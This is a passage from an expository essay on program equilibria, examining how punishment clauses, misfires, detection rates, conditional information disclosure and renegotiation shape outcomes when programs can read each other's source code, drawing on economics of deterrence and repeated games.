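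Tennenholtz's program has much the same structure, with one agreement and one punishment for each player, however that player deviates. But his punishments don't have to be equilibria, because programs carry them out without incentives.

In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose one of two options. Each player gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options. But in the repeated game, no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4, however patient they are. Since they always get the same payoff, they can't reward a punisher without rewarding the deviator equally.

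Programs can sustain a payoff of 0 for everyone. Suppose the agreement is that players 1 and 2 choose the first option and player 3 chooses the second. Everyone would earn 1 if player 3 could switch to the first option unpunished. But if the text of player 3's program differs from what was agreed, the other two programs choose different options from each other, and the payoff is still 0. Removing the limit on punishment therefore lets programs enforce an outcome that is as bad as the game allows for everyone.

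### Adding a harsher action to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The same thing can happen if a game contains a more destructive action. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also choose H, which gives both players −10 whatever the other does.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −10, −10 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
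| **Row plays H** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

An author could now write a version of CliqueBot that plays H, instead of defecting, against any program that isn't an exact copy. Two copies still get 3 each. An author who submits something else against it gets −10, compared with at most 1 against the ordinary CliqueBot. Both threats deter, so adding H doesn't help sustain mutual cooperation.

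H does lower the minimax value, from 1 to −10. By the folk theorem for programs, players can then enforce any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least −10, including bargains that a player would have rejected in the ordinary game.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Program equilibrium without H? | Program equilibrium with H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Row cooperates, Column cooperates 60% of the time | 1.8, 3.8 | Yes | Yes |
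| Row cooperates, Column cooperates one time in three | 1, 4.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Row cooperates, Column always defects | 0, 5 | No | Yes |
| Both play H | −10, −10 | – | Yes |

Without H, any bargain must leave Row with at least 1. Adding H lets Column's program punish anything except unconditional surrender, so Row accepts a payoff of 0 to avoid −10.

An author can't avoid this risk just by leaving H out of their own program. Row's minimax value depends on what Column can do, and Column can still play H. Both players would have a better guarantee if H did not exist.

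Jessica Taylor's dialogue *hell is game theory folk theorems* argues that a costly punishment option allows more bad equilibria without allowing more good ones. Its main example has 100 prisoners, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings, and everyone wants it as low as possible. Yet it can be an equilibrium for all of them to choose 99. If anyone chooses a lower setting, they all choose 100 in the next round, and the extra heat outweighs the brief relief.

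Programs could produce this result in a single round. Each would choose 99 if all the programs had the same source code and 100 if any differed. If one prisoner submitted a program that chose 30, the other 99 programs would choose 100, and the temperature would be 99.3 degrees. That is worse than 99, so no prisoner gains by deviating alone.

Several readers of the dialogue objected that nobody would behave like this. One pointed out that if two prisoners chose 30, the temperature would be at most 98.6 degrees, even if the other 98 punished them. No player can gain by deviating from the equilibrium alone, but two can gain by deviating together.

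The objection also applies when both players choose H, since both would gain by abandoning that outcome together. It does not apply when Row gets 0 and Column gets 5, because Column has no reason to join Row in changing the outcome. The more realistic danger of H is therefore that one player will exploit the other, not that both will suffer pointlessly.

### The cost of a mistake

The argument that harsher threats do no harm if they are never carried out also assumes that programs never punish by mistake. But a compliant program can fail a test because of an extra space, an unfinished proof or a false signal. Tennenholtz's assumption about bugs is harmless only because nobody submits a buggy program in his equilibrium.

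Suppose two copies of CliqueBot meet, and each misfires with probability η, independently of the other. If the punishment is defection, one misfire gives the program that misfires 5 and the other 0. If both misfire, each gets 1. The average payoff is therefore

3(1 − η)² + 5η(1 − η) + η² = 3 − η − η²,

or about 3 − η when η is small. If the punishment is H, a misfire by either program gives both −10, and the average is

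3(1 − η)² − 10[1 − (1 − η)²] = 3 − 26η + 13η²,

or about 3 − 26η.

| Chance that each program misfires | Payoff if the punishment is defection | Payoff if the punishment is H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 2.99 | 2.74 |
| 5% | 2.95 | 1.73 |
| 10% | 2.89 | 0.53 |

Misfires do little overall harm under the milder clause because most of what one player loses goes to the other. A player gains 2 when their own program misfires and loses 3 when the opponent's does. Under H, each player loses 13 whichever program misfires.

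If the chance of a misfire is more than about 8 per cent, players threatening each other with H get less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. The threat may still deter them from leaving the arrangement, because an author who submits a program that always defects gets −10 if the other program detects it.

Misfires also weaken deterrence, because complying is less attractive if it doesn't reliably avoid punishment. Stigler makes this point about convicting innocent people in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). In Polinsky and Shavell's model, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals reduce deterrence equally. If a guilty person escapes conviction with probability a, and an innocent person is convicted with probability c, the difference in expected punishment between breaking and keeping the law is multiplied by 1 − a − c.

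Even so, Polinsky and Shavell find that wrongful convictions alone do not always justify a lighter sentence. If people care only about the expected length of their sentence, the state can lengthen sentences and investigate fewer people, which also reduces wrongful convictions. Innocent people then spend no more time in prison overall, and the state saves money.

H remains a worse punishment than defection despite this argument. Suppose the programs always detect a deviation. An author could then apply H in only 2 out of 15 cases and still deter an opponent that always defects, whose average payoff would be 5 × 13/15 − 10 × 2/15 = 3. Punishing less often would reduce the losses from misfires, giving each player about 3 − 3.5η. But a program that responded by defecting half the time would deter the same opponent and give each player about 3 − 0.5η. For the same deterrence, H causes larger losses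 because it also hurts the punisher.

Filan suggests that a good program should fail "not so badly" when something goes wrong, and Oesterheld tells him that players should still get a decent payoff after a harmless deviation. The argument that harsher threats do no harm if they are never carried out gives programmers no reason to care about this, because it covers only the case where everyone's program works as intended.

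### How harsh does a threat need to be?

The best case for severity is that a program may fail to detect a deviation. Suppose it detects an opponent that always defects with probability p. If it doesn't detect the opponent, it cooperates, and the opponent gets 5. If it does, the opponent gets the punished payoff m. Since complying earns 3, the threat deters if

5(1 − p) + pm ≤ 3.

Rearranging gives

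m ≤ (3 − 5(1 − p))/p,

which is the same as m ≤ 5 − 2/p. The lower the chance of detection, the harsher the punishment has to be.

| Chance of detection, p | Highest punished payoff that deters | A response that produces it | Each player's payoff with a small misfire rate η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Defect half the time | About 3 − 0.5η |
| 0.5 | 1 | Always defect | About 3 − η |
| 0.25 | −3 | Play H four times in 11, otherwise defect | About 3 − 10.1η |
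| 0.1 | −15 | None | – |

The punished payoff in the first row is 3, no worse than the payoff from complying, because when detection is certain the punishment only has to remove the gain from defecting. Punishing with defection alone is enough to deter if p is at least 1/2, and punishing with H alone is enough if p is at least 2/15. Below 2/15, even a payoff of −10 is too high to deter.

These figures leave out the effect of misfires on deterrence, which is small for the threat of defection but large for the threat of H. With a misfire rate of 10 per cent, the threat of H requires a detection rate of about 0.30 to deter, compared with 0.13 without misfires.

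*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) describes the trade-off between detection and severity. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by spending their time on something else. A fine of f and a probability p of conviction reduce the expected income from the offence by pf. If offenders are neutral about risk, only this product matters, so a small chance of a large fine deters as much as a large chance of a small fine with the same pf.

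The Prisoner's Dilemma formula has the same form. If f is the drop from 5 to the punished payoff m, the condition is pf ≥ 2, where 2 is the gain from an undetected defection. At p = 0.25, the drop must be at least 8.

Becker concluded that, for risk-neutral offenders, the state would do best to lower the probability of conviction almost to zero and raise the fine to match, because police and courts are expensive while a fine only transfers money. The equivalent for a program would be to save computing time by inspecting its opponent's code less thoroughly and to threaten a harsher punishment.

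But Becker distinguishes fines from punishments such as prison, where society usually loses more than the offender does. H is closer to prison. This difference would not matter if nobody were punished, but with misfires, the average loss from H is part of what compliant players lose.

In Becker's model, if offenders like taking risks, raising the chance of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually has the larger effect. Game theorists normally assume that payoffs already reflect each player's attitude to risk, so the formula needs no separate adjustment unless the payoffs are estimated in money.

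### When severity can't replace detection

In the table above, a sufficiently harsh punishment would make up for a low detection rate, as long as the rate is above zero. This is no longer true if several players have to punish together and each relies on separate evidence.

In the three-pirates game from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a lone defector gets 14 gold pieces instead of 10, and it takes two lawyers to cut everyone's share to 9. Without shared random numbers, a pirate who defects with probability 3/4 averages more than 10 gold pieces whether the other two respond by using lawyers, by defecting, or by any mixture of these.

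Defecting in response is a poor punishment here because pirate 1 keeps 14 pieces when it defects, however many others do. The punishment hurts pirate 1 only when it cooperates, which happens one time in four.

To see why making the lawyers harsher may not help, suppose they were the only punishment and reduced everyone's payoff by K pieces instead of one. If pirate 1 defects with probability q, each of the others detects this with probability at most q. They both hire lawyers at most q² of the time, so pirate 1's average is at least

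10 + 4q − Kq² − 4q³.

For any K, pirate 1 can defect with a probability q small enough that the gain of 4q outweighs the losses. Even if K were 100, defecting 2 per cent of the time would raise the average to about 10.04. No fixed penalty is harsh enough to prevent this, because the pirate can make joint punishment less likely by defecting less often.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs that learn about their opponents only by simulating them cannot solve the original pirates' problem without shared random numbers, however many simulations they run. The proof assumes that the programs still finish when one player deviates. It treats each program as running at a random depth, which is the number of layers of simulation beneath it. A program can observe a deviation only if the deviation occurs at a lower depth than its own.

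1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever the program is at depth t or more.
2. For lawyers to make this unprofitable, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
3. Now suppose pirate 2 defects whenever its program is at depth t + 1 or more. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
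4. This contradicts step 1, in which t was the greatest such depth.

Each program would have to look further back than the other. If the programs share their random numbers, they can hire lawyers together, and a punishment as mild as losing one gold piece is then enough to deter defection. A pirate who always defects gets 14 at the first simulated step and 9 at every later one. If the probability of being at the first step is ε, the pirate's average is 9 + 5ε, which is no more than 10 when ε is at most 1/5.

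### Proportionate or maximal?

A clause that threatens the maximum punishment for any offence also gives an author who expects to be punished no reason to limit the damage. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose a smaller offence over a larger one.

The same problem affects an author who wants to cooperate but doesn't know the exact text that the other program requires. Suppose that program detects a difference half the time and plays H whenever it does. The author then gets −3.5 on average by cooperating and −2.5 by defecting, so defecting is better. With FairBot, the author could earn 3 by submitting any program that FairBot could prove cooperative.

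Abreu's result that the punishment need not fit the crime is consistent with Stigler. In Abreu's equilibria, nobody deviates, so it makes no difference whether a larger deviation would bring a harsher punishment. Stigler considers people whom the threat has failed to deter. Program authors who make mistakes, or who cannot tell what the other program will accept, are in a similar position.

Polinsky and Shavell add a reason to vary punishments that applies even if everyone is deterred. When the same police patrols can catch both minor and serious offenders, they have to be frequent enough to deter the serious ones. Minor offenders then face the same chance of being caught, so a small penalty is enough to deter them. Reading a program is similar if one inspection can reveal both occasional and constant defection.

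An opponent that defects with probability x gains 2x when undetected, so to deter it, its payoff must fall by at least 2x/p when the program detects it. At p = 0.25, deterring constant defection requires a fall of 8, which is impossible without H. For an opponent that defects 5 per cent of the time, a fall of 0.4 is enough. The program can impose this without H by defecting about 13 per cent of the time when it detects the deviation.

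Polinsky and Shavell recommend that the state use fines as far as possible before it turns to prison, since prison costs more to impose. The misfire figures support a similar order for programs, with defection used first and H added only if defection isn't enough.

An author who is unsure about p still has some reason to threaten more than defection. If the author assumes a detection rate of 0.5 and the true rate is 0.4, the threat of defection fails, because an opponent that always defects averages 3.4. Playing H one time in 11 and otherwise defecting would deter this opponent. The expected loss from misfires would then be about 3.3η, compared with η for defection alone and 26η for a clause that always plays H.

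A maximal clause is therefore as good as a proportionate one only if misfires are practically impossible and the authors have already reached an agreement that both can accept. It is necessary only if the detection probability p is barely above 2/15. Otherwise a proportionate clause deters just as well and gives compliant players more. Improving detection helps more than adding severity. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 removes the need for H and cuts the loss from misfires from about 10.1η to η. This is worthwhile as long as the closer inspection reduces payoffs by less than it saves.

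## Is punishment ever carried out in equilibrium?

Errors in the tests make programs punish each other even when every author has complied. If the tests never err, there is a short argument that punishment is never carried out in equilibrium. That argument depends on what the authors know about each other when they submit their programs.

### The argument that punishment never happens

Suppose each player submits a single program, everyone knows which programs the others will submit, and player i's program triggers the others' punishment clauses. Suppose also that player i could avoid the punishment and earn more by submitting a different program p′ᵢ. Then

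Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′ᵢ, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ),

so by definition the original programs were not in equilibrium. No program equilibrium can therefore contain a punishment that the punished player could profitably have avoided.

CliqueBot, for example, punishes DefectBot, but the pair is not an equilibrium because DefectBot's author gets 1 and would have got 3 by submitting CliqueBot. CliqueBot and FairBot punish each other, but they are not an equilibrium either, because either author could have got 3 by copying the other's program.

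The argument doesn't cover cases where being punished is no worse than complying. In the lopsided bargain where Row always cooperates and Column cooperates one time in three, Row gets exactly 1. Row's author could submit DefectBot instead, trigger Column's punishment clause and still get 1. Column's program then defects, which is the best reply to DefectBot, so these two programs are also in equilibrium. Column gets 1 instead of the 4.33 from the bargain. If Column's program offered to cooperate only one time in four, Row would get 0.75 by complying, and Row's author would prefer the punishment.

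The argument also does not show that equilibrium outcomes are harmless. Players can use the devices of Kalai and colleagues to enforce some wasteful lotteries. In the entry game, the two firms could use their devices to agree on a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of a price war, a 45 per cent chance that the entrant stays out and a 45 per cent chance that the incumbent accommodates it. The entrant would average 0.35 and the incumbent 1.25, more than either could guarantee itself without the agreement. A price war would then be part of the agreement, although an observer might think that the incumbent had carried out a threat.

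### Punishment inside a simulation

A punishment clause can also run without hurting anyone. For example, a program might test FairBot by running it against DefectBot. FairBot's punishment clause then makes it defect, but nobody receives the payoff of 1, because payoffs depend only on the actions that programs output in the real game.

In the simulated repeated games of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the last step is the real run and the earlier steps are simulations. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two programs share their random numbers, so that both are always at the same step. One program cooperates at step 1 and afterwards copies what its opponent did at the previous step. The opponent defects at step 1 and cooperates at every later step.

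| Step at which the real run falls | Chance | Copying program | Opponent | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Cooperates | Defects | 5 |
| 2 | 9% | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |
| 3 or later | 81% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 |

In 81 per cent of games, the defection and the retaliation both happen only in simulation, and each player gets 3. The threat still deters defection, because the opponent averages 2.93 across all games, slightly less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

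The same result comes from a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The opponent would collect 29.3 in total on average, and multiplying by ε gives 2.93. The paper proves that this relation holds whenever all the programs, except at most one, are the simulating programs it describes and share their random numbers. In any single game, most of the punishment may happen only in simulation, but a deviator's average loss over many games equals its average total loss in the repeated game multiplied by ε.

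The simulated punishments use up only computing time, though they can use a lot of it, because each program runs all the programs at every earlier step, and those runs start further simulations. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to stop eventually. It becomes finite if the programs store the result of each simulation and reuse it.

### Two versions of CliqueBot

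Suppose two versions of CliqueBot, A and B, differ by one space, and each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both authors toss a coin to choose between them, and neither sees the other's result.

Half the time, the authors submit the same version and each gets 3. The other half, both punishment clauses apply and each gets 1, so the average is 2. To check that this is an equilibrium, consider what Row's author can do:

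- Submitting A earns 3 if Column submits A and 1 if Column submits B, which averages 2.
- Submitting B also averages 2, for the same reason.
- Any other text fails both versions' tests. Column's program therefore defects, and Row gets at most 1.

No program gets Row more than 2, and the same is true for Column. The players are therefore in equilibrium, although they punish each other half the time. When A meets B, each player would have done better with the other version, but neither could have known this when choosing. The argument that punishment is never carried out in equilibrium fails because it depends on each player submitting one known program.

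The average payoff falls as the number of versions grows. With k equally likely versions, it is 1 + 2/k. With ten, it is 1.2, and the programs punish each other in nine games out of ten.

This equilibrium is fragile, though. If Row's author thinks Column will submit A with probability a, submitting A earns Row 1 + 2a and submitting B earns 3 − 2a. If a is even slightly above 1/2, Row does best to submit A. Column's author will submit A too if they expect this, and both then get 3. They could also each get 3 by tossing one shared coin to choose the version, or by submitting FairBot, whose test ignores the difference in spacing.

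*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests choosing programs at random to produce the shared random numbers that some joint punishments need. Each author writes a random string of bits into their program, and the programs combine the strings into one. No author can influence the result as long as the others choose their strings uniformly. The programs don't punish each other for containing different strings, because they test behaviour rather than text.

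A string of limited length creates a difficulty because it gives the simulated game a last step. A program that could detect that it was at this step could safely defect, because nobody would be simulating it. The hope in the paper is that with long strings, detecting this would take a great deal of computation and gain the program almost nothing.

### When a player's strength is secret

In all these examples, the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs whose owners have private information. In its example, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. The winner gets the whole territory, but fighting lowers both countries' payoffs. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

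Suppose that country 2 is strong with probability 0.25, that it would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and that war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

| | Country 1's payoff from war | Country 2's payoff from war |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 2 is strong** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Country 2 is weak** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Country 1 could offer 0.6, which country 2 would accept whether strong or weak, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. With the low offer, country 1 would keep 0.8 three times in four and get 0.2 from war otherwise, for an average of 0.65. It therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the general condition for this. With these payoffs, it holds whenever the chance that country 2 is strong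 is below 2/3.

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, studied conditional commitments that players make after learning their own private information, which they cannot prove to each other. The equilibrium payoffs are the feasible ones that meet two conditions. They must be interim individually rational, meaning that each player, given what they privately know, gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. They must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain if the agreement treated them as though their private information were different.

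No completely peaceful agreement meets both conditions here. Without war, country 2's share can't depend on its strength, since a weak country would claim to be strong. The share must be at least 0.6, because a strong country can get that much by fighting. This leaves country 1 with at most 0.4, but it could average 0.5 by always fighting.

The countries can still reduce the amount of war. Suppose they agree to fight with probability f if country 2 claims to be strong, and otherwise to give it 0.6. A weak country that made this claim would average

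0.2f + 0.6(1 − f) = 0.6 − 0.4f,

so the agreement must give it at least this much for admitting that it is weak. If it gives exactly this much, country 1 averages 0.4 + 0.25f. For country 1 to get its 0.5, f has to be at least 0.4.

War then breaks out in 40 per cent of the cases in which country 2 is strong, so the overall chance of war is one in ten instead of one in four. All of these wars are against a strong country that told the truth. The agreement has to include them, because otherwise a weak country would gain by lying about its strength.

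### Disclosure with conditions

If country 2 can prove how strong it is, a strong country will prove it and receive 0.6 without fighting. Country 1 will then infer that a country that offers no proof is weak. Economists call this unravelling, and it prevents the war without any conditional commitments.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, however, the inspectors who assess country 2's army would also discover a weak point, which country 1 could then attack by surprise. Without this information, country 1 would have to guess between two locations, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Suppose a successful surprise attack reduces country 2's payoff by 0.2. If country 2 is strong, letting the inspectors in would leave it with 0.4, compared with 0.6 from going to war, so it refuses and the war takes place.

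DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with devices that can disclose information conditionally. Country 2's device discloses everything only if country 1's device commits to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, which is 0.1 more than each would get from war. A weak country 2 gets 0.3 and can't pretend to be strong, because others can verify whatever it discloses.

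With conditional disclosure, agreements no longer have to be incentive compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are then all those that are feasible and interim individually rational, including every efficient outcome. If all the players submit the agreed devices, the devices disclose their owners' information to each other and play the agreed actions. If one player submits something else, the remaining devices still share information with each other to coordinate the punishment, but they disclose nothing to the deviator, because the punishment may depend on keeping the deviator uncertain. In equilibrium nobody deviates, so this punishment is never carried out.

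They also describe a program that does this by simulation, modelled on εGroundedFairBot. It counts disclosing information and playing the agreed action as cooperation. When everyone submits the program, they always reach the agreed outcome. A deviator may gain slightly, by at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game if ε is 0.01. The program has to cut some simulations short to guarantee that it stops, so it occasionally punishes a program that might have cooperated.

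Conflict can therefore remain if players cannot prove what they know, or if proving it would expose them to exploitation and they can't attach conditions to the disclosure. Programs face the second problem because an opponent who reads their source code may find the owner's private information there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for a player's strategy from the code that contains its secrets. They also suggest that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

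Repeated play works less well than commitment when players have private information. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, study games in which players know their own payoffs and can punish another player as harshly as possible without knowing that player's type. If the players don't discount the future, commitments in a single round could achieve every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. But *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that the repeated game may have no equilibrium, whereas payoffs achievable by commitment always exist. With discounting, Forges and Salomon find equilibria of a public good game in which the players behave as in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

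### Two programs that do not give way

Authors can also be wrong about which programs they will face. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with the Scheduling Game, in which two people each have an AI assistant choose a meeting time. The meeting takes place only if both choose the same time.

| | Player 2 chooses Slot 1 | Player 2 chooses Slot 2 | Player 2 chooses Slot 3 |
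|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player could submit a stubborn program, which always chooses that player's favourite slot. A flexible program chooses the opponent's favourite slot if the opponent's code is exactly the stubborn program, and its owner's favourite slot otherwise.

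| | Player 2 submits the flexible program | Player 2 submits the stubborn program |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits the flexible program** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 submits the stubborn program** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The flexible program seems sensible because it gets its owner's favourite slot from any opponent that gives way and avoids a clash with the stubborn program. Each player might therefore expect the other to submit it.

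Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2's program is flexible with probability b and otherwise stubborn. The stubborn program then earns player 1 an average of 3b. No other program can earn more than 1, and player 1 can be sure of 1 with a program that always chooses Slot 2. So the stubborn program is the best choice if b is at least 1/3. The same is true for player 2, so if both think the other's program is flexible with probability at least 1/3, both submit stubborn programs. Player 1's assistant chooses Slot 1, player 2's chooses Slot 2, and both players get 0.

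DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each program is the best choice given its author's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right. It isn't a program equilibrium, because either player would have got 1 by choosing the other's slot. The result is therefore consistent with the "never" argument, but players who have to guess what they will face can take little reassurance from that. The paper's remedy is to have the programs renegotiate when their choices clash, which helps only if they can revise what they were going to do.

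The clash can happen even when beliefs are correct. Suppose each author submits an insistent program with probability 3/4 and a yielding one otherwise. Against either of the other author's two programs, the insistent program chooses its own author's favourite slot, and the yielding program chooses the other author's favourite. Both punish any other text by choosing the other author's favourite with probability 1/7 and each of the remaining two slots with probability 3/7.

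For player 1, the insistent program earns 3 × 1/4 and the yielding one earns 1 × 3/4, so both average 0.75. Any other program averages 3/7, or about 0.43, whichever slot it chooses. The same holds for player 2, so this is an equilibrium. Although both players know the odds, they miss the meeting in 10 cases out of 16 and average 0.75 each, less than the 1 they would both get from Slot 3.

### Commitments that may not hold

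Clashes can also happen between authors who choose their programs without randomising and know exactly what the other has chosen. This requires only that commitments sometimes fail, for example because an author finds a way to override the program. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) credits Vincent Crawford with showing in 1982 that two bargainers will both commit to aggressive demands if each commitment is likely enough to fail.

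In a simple version, two authors divide one unit of money. Each commits to a demand, and each commitment holds with probability ρ, independently of the other. If both commitments hold and the demands add up to more than one unit, neither author gets anything. If only one commitment holds, that author gets what they demanded and the other gets the rest. If neither holds, they split the money equally.

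Suppose both authors commit to demanding half. An author who demanded everything instead would gain 1/2 with probability ρ(1 − ρ), when only their own commitment held, and lose 1/2 with probability ρ², when both held. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss if ρ is below 1/2.

At ρ = 0.4, both players demanding everything is an equilibrium. Both commitments hold 16 per cent of the time, and then neither player gets anything. Each player averages 0.42, compared with the 0.5 they would get if both demanded half.

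Miettinen and Vanberg extend the analysis to more than two parties who bargain over several rounds. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay, and the parties can avoid delay only if there are few of them and their commitments are reliable enough. If an agreement needs anything less than unanimous consent, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can leave out whoever demands too much, so the parties compete to be included.

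### When bad luck looks like cheating

The theory of repeated games also has a well-known case of punishment on the equilibrium path. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider a cartel of firms that restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm can observe only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls if another firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

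The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to their ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, then go back to restricting output. If the punishment lasts long enough and the trigger price is well chosen, "no firm ever defects from the cartel", and every firm knows this. The firms therefore know that a low price is always due to weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. If they skipped it because they believed nobody had cheated, a firm could overproduce and the others would blame weak demand.

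The same thing happens in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the players see only a public signal. Suppose the signal is bad 10 per cent of the time when both players cooperate and 50 per cent of the time when one of them defects. After a bad signal, both defect for a fixed number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment must last at least five rounds to deter defection.

Both players then cooperate whenever they are supposed to, but a bad signal ends each spell of cooperation after ten rounds on average. They spend about a third of all rounds punishing each other. The total discounted payoff is 24.6, compared with 30 if they could observe each other's actions. Shortening the punishment to four rounds would raise this payoff if both still cooperated, but each player would then gain by defecting.

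Green and Porter point out that this waste disappears when firms can detect cheating with certainty. If firms take turns winning contracts by sealed bid, for instance, a firm that bids low out of turn exposes itself immediately, so no firm does. Similarly, the two CliqueBots with the same text don't have to carry out punishment in equilibrium for their threats to be credible, since each can be sure from the code that the other complies.

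Programs with unreliable tests are like Green and Porter's firms. An author may know that the other author has complied and still do best to keep a punishment clause that sometimes misfires, because removing it would make defection safe. The wars in the example without disclosure happen for the same reason. A country that claims to be strong may be telling the truth, just as a low price may be due to weak demand, and the agreement deters false claims only by sometimes punishing true ones. Better information reduces punishment in both cases, through more accurate tests in the first and conditional disclosure in the second.

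The punishment between the two versions of CliqueBot deters no one extra, and it weakens the deterrent against submitting other programs. When both authors randomise between the versions, an author who submits some other program gets at most 1 instead of 2, a loss of at least 1. If both had settled on version A, the loss would be at least 2. The two authors have failed to coordinate, and they need to agree on the program's text rather than improve its test.

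The missed meeting in the Scheduling Game is also a failure to coordinate, but it is harder to fix because each player prefers a different agreement. The bargainers whose commitments may fail have a different problem. They could agree to demand half each, but when ρ is below 1/2, either would gain by breaking that agreement. Their choice of commitments is a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, and the deadlock that sometimes results is not severe enough to deter them.

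Price wars are therefore poor evidence that a cartel has failed. Green and Porter argue that a working cartel can also produce repeated price wars, and they reject the common view that these must come from firms repeatedly trying and failing to collude. Mutual defection between two programs is just as ambiguous. It could come from a clause that deters defection but occasionally misfires, or from two programmers who would both have cooperated if they had chosen the same source code.

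## Do punishment clauses survive if agents can rewrite their code?

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel model start a price war even though they know that nobody has cheated. If they could meet first, they would all gain by calling it off. But if they expected to do so, the threat would no longer stop them from cheating. The same problem arises if programmers can change their code after seeing that it is about to punish someone.

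### Agreeing to forgive in a repeated game

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players could agree to abandon permanent retaliation. Neither grim player gains by giving up retaliation alone, but the cheated player could suggest that they both overlook the defection and resume cooperating, which would benefit them both. If they believed before the defection that they could sustain cooperation, Farrell and Maskin see no reason for them to stop believing it afterwards.

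Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows in a small example that players can lose by being able to renegotiate. Two players play this game twice:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

They plan to play A in the first round. In the second, they will both play B if both kept to the plan, and C otherwise. A player who switches to B in the first round gains 1 but then loses 2, so the plan works if the players are patient enough, and each gets 7 in total. Suppose they can talk between the rounds. After a deviation they would agree to play B, since B gives each of them 3 and C gives only 1. A player who deviates then loses nothing in the second round, so they can't sustain A in the first. The best they can do is play B twice,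 for a total of 6 each.

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never both gain by switching from what it prescribes after one history to what it prescribes after another. The grim strategy fails because it gives each player 3 per round after some histories and 1 after others. Constant defection passes because it prescribes the same thing after every history, which is why Farrell and Maskin call the condition weak. Their strong version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium be better for both players.

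### Punishments that the punisher enjoys

To survive renegotiation, a punishment must leave the punisher at least as well off as before. Theorem 1 in Farrell and Maskin's paper makes this precise for two players. Suppose the players want to sustain average payoffs of v₁ and v₂, each above the player's minimax value. To punish player 1, they need a pair of actions a¹ such that

c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂.

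Here c₁(a¹) is the most player 1 could get against player 2's action in the pair, and g₂(a¹) is what player 2 gets if both play the pair. Punishing player 2 requires a similar pair. If both pairs exist and the players are patient enough, v₁ and v₂ are payoffs of a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The conditions are also necessary, except that c₁(a¹) may sometimes equal v₁.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair of actions that punishes Row has Row cooperate while Column defects. Row gets 0 and could get at most 1 by defecting, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Column gets 5 instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive Row early.

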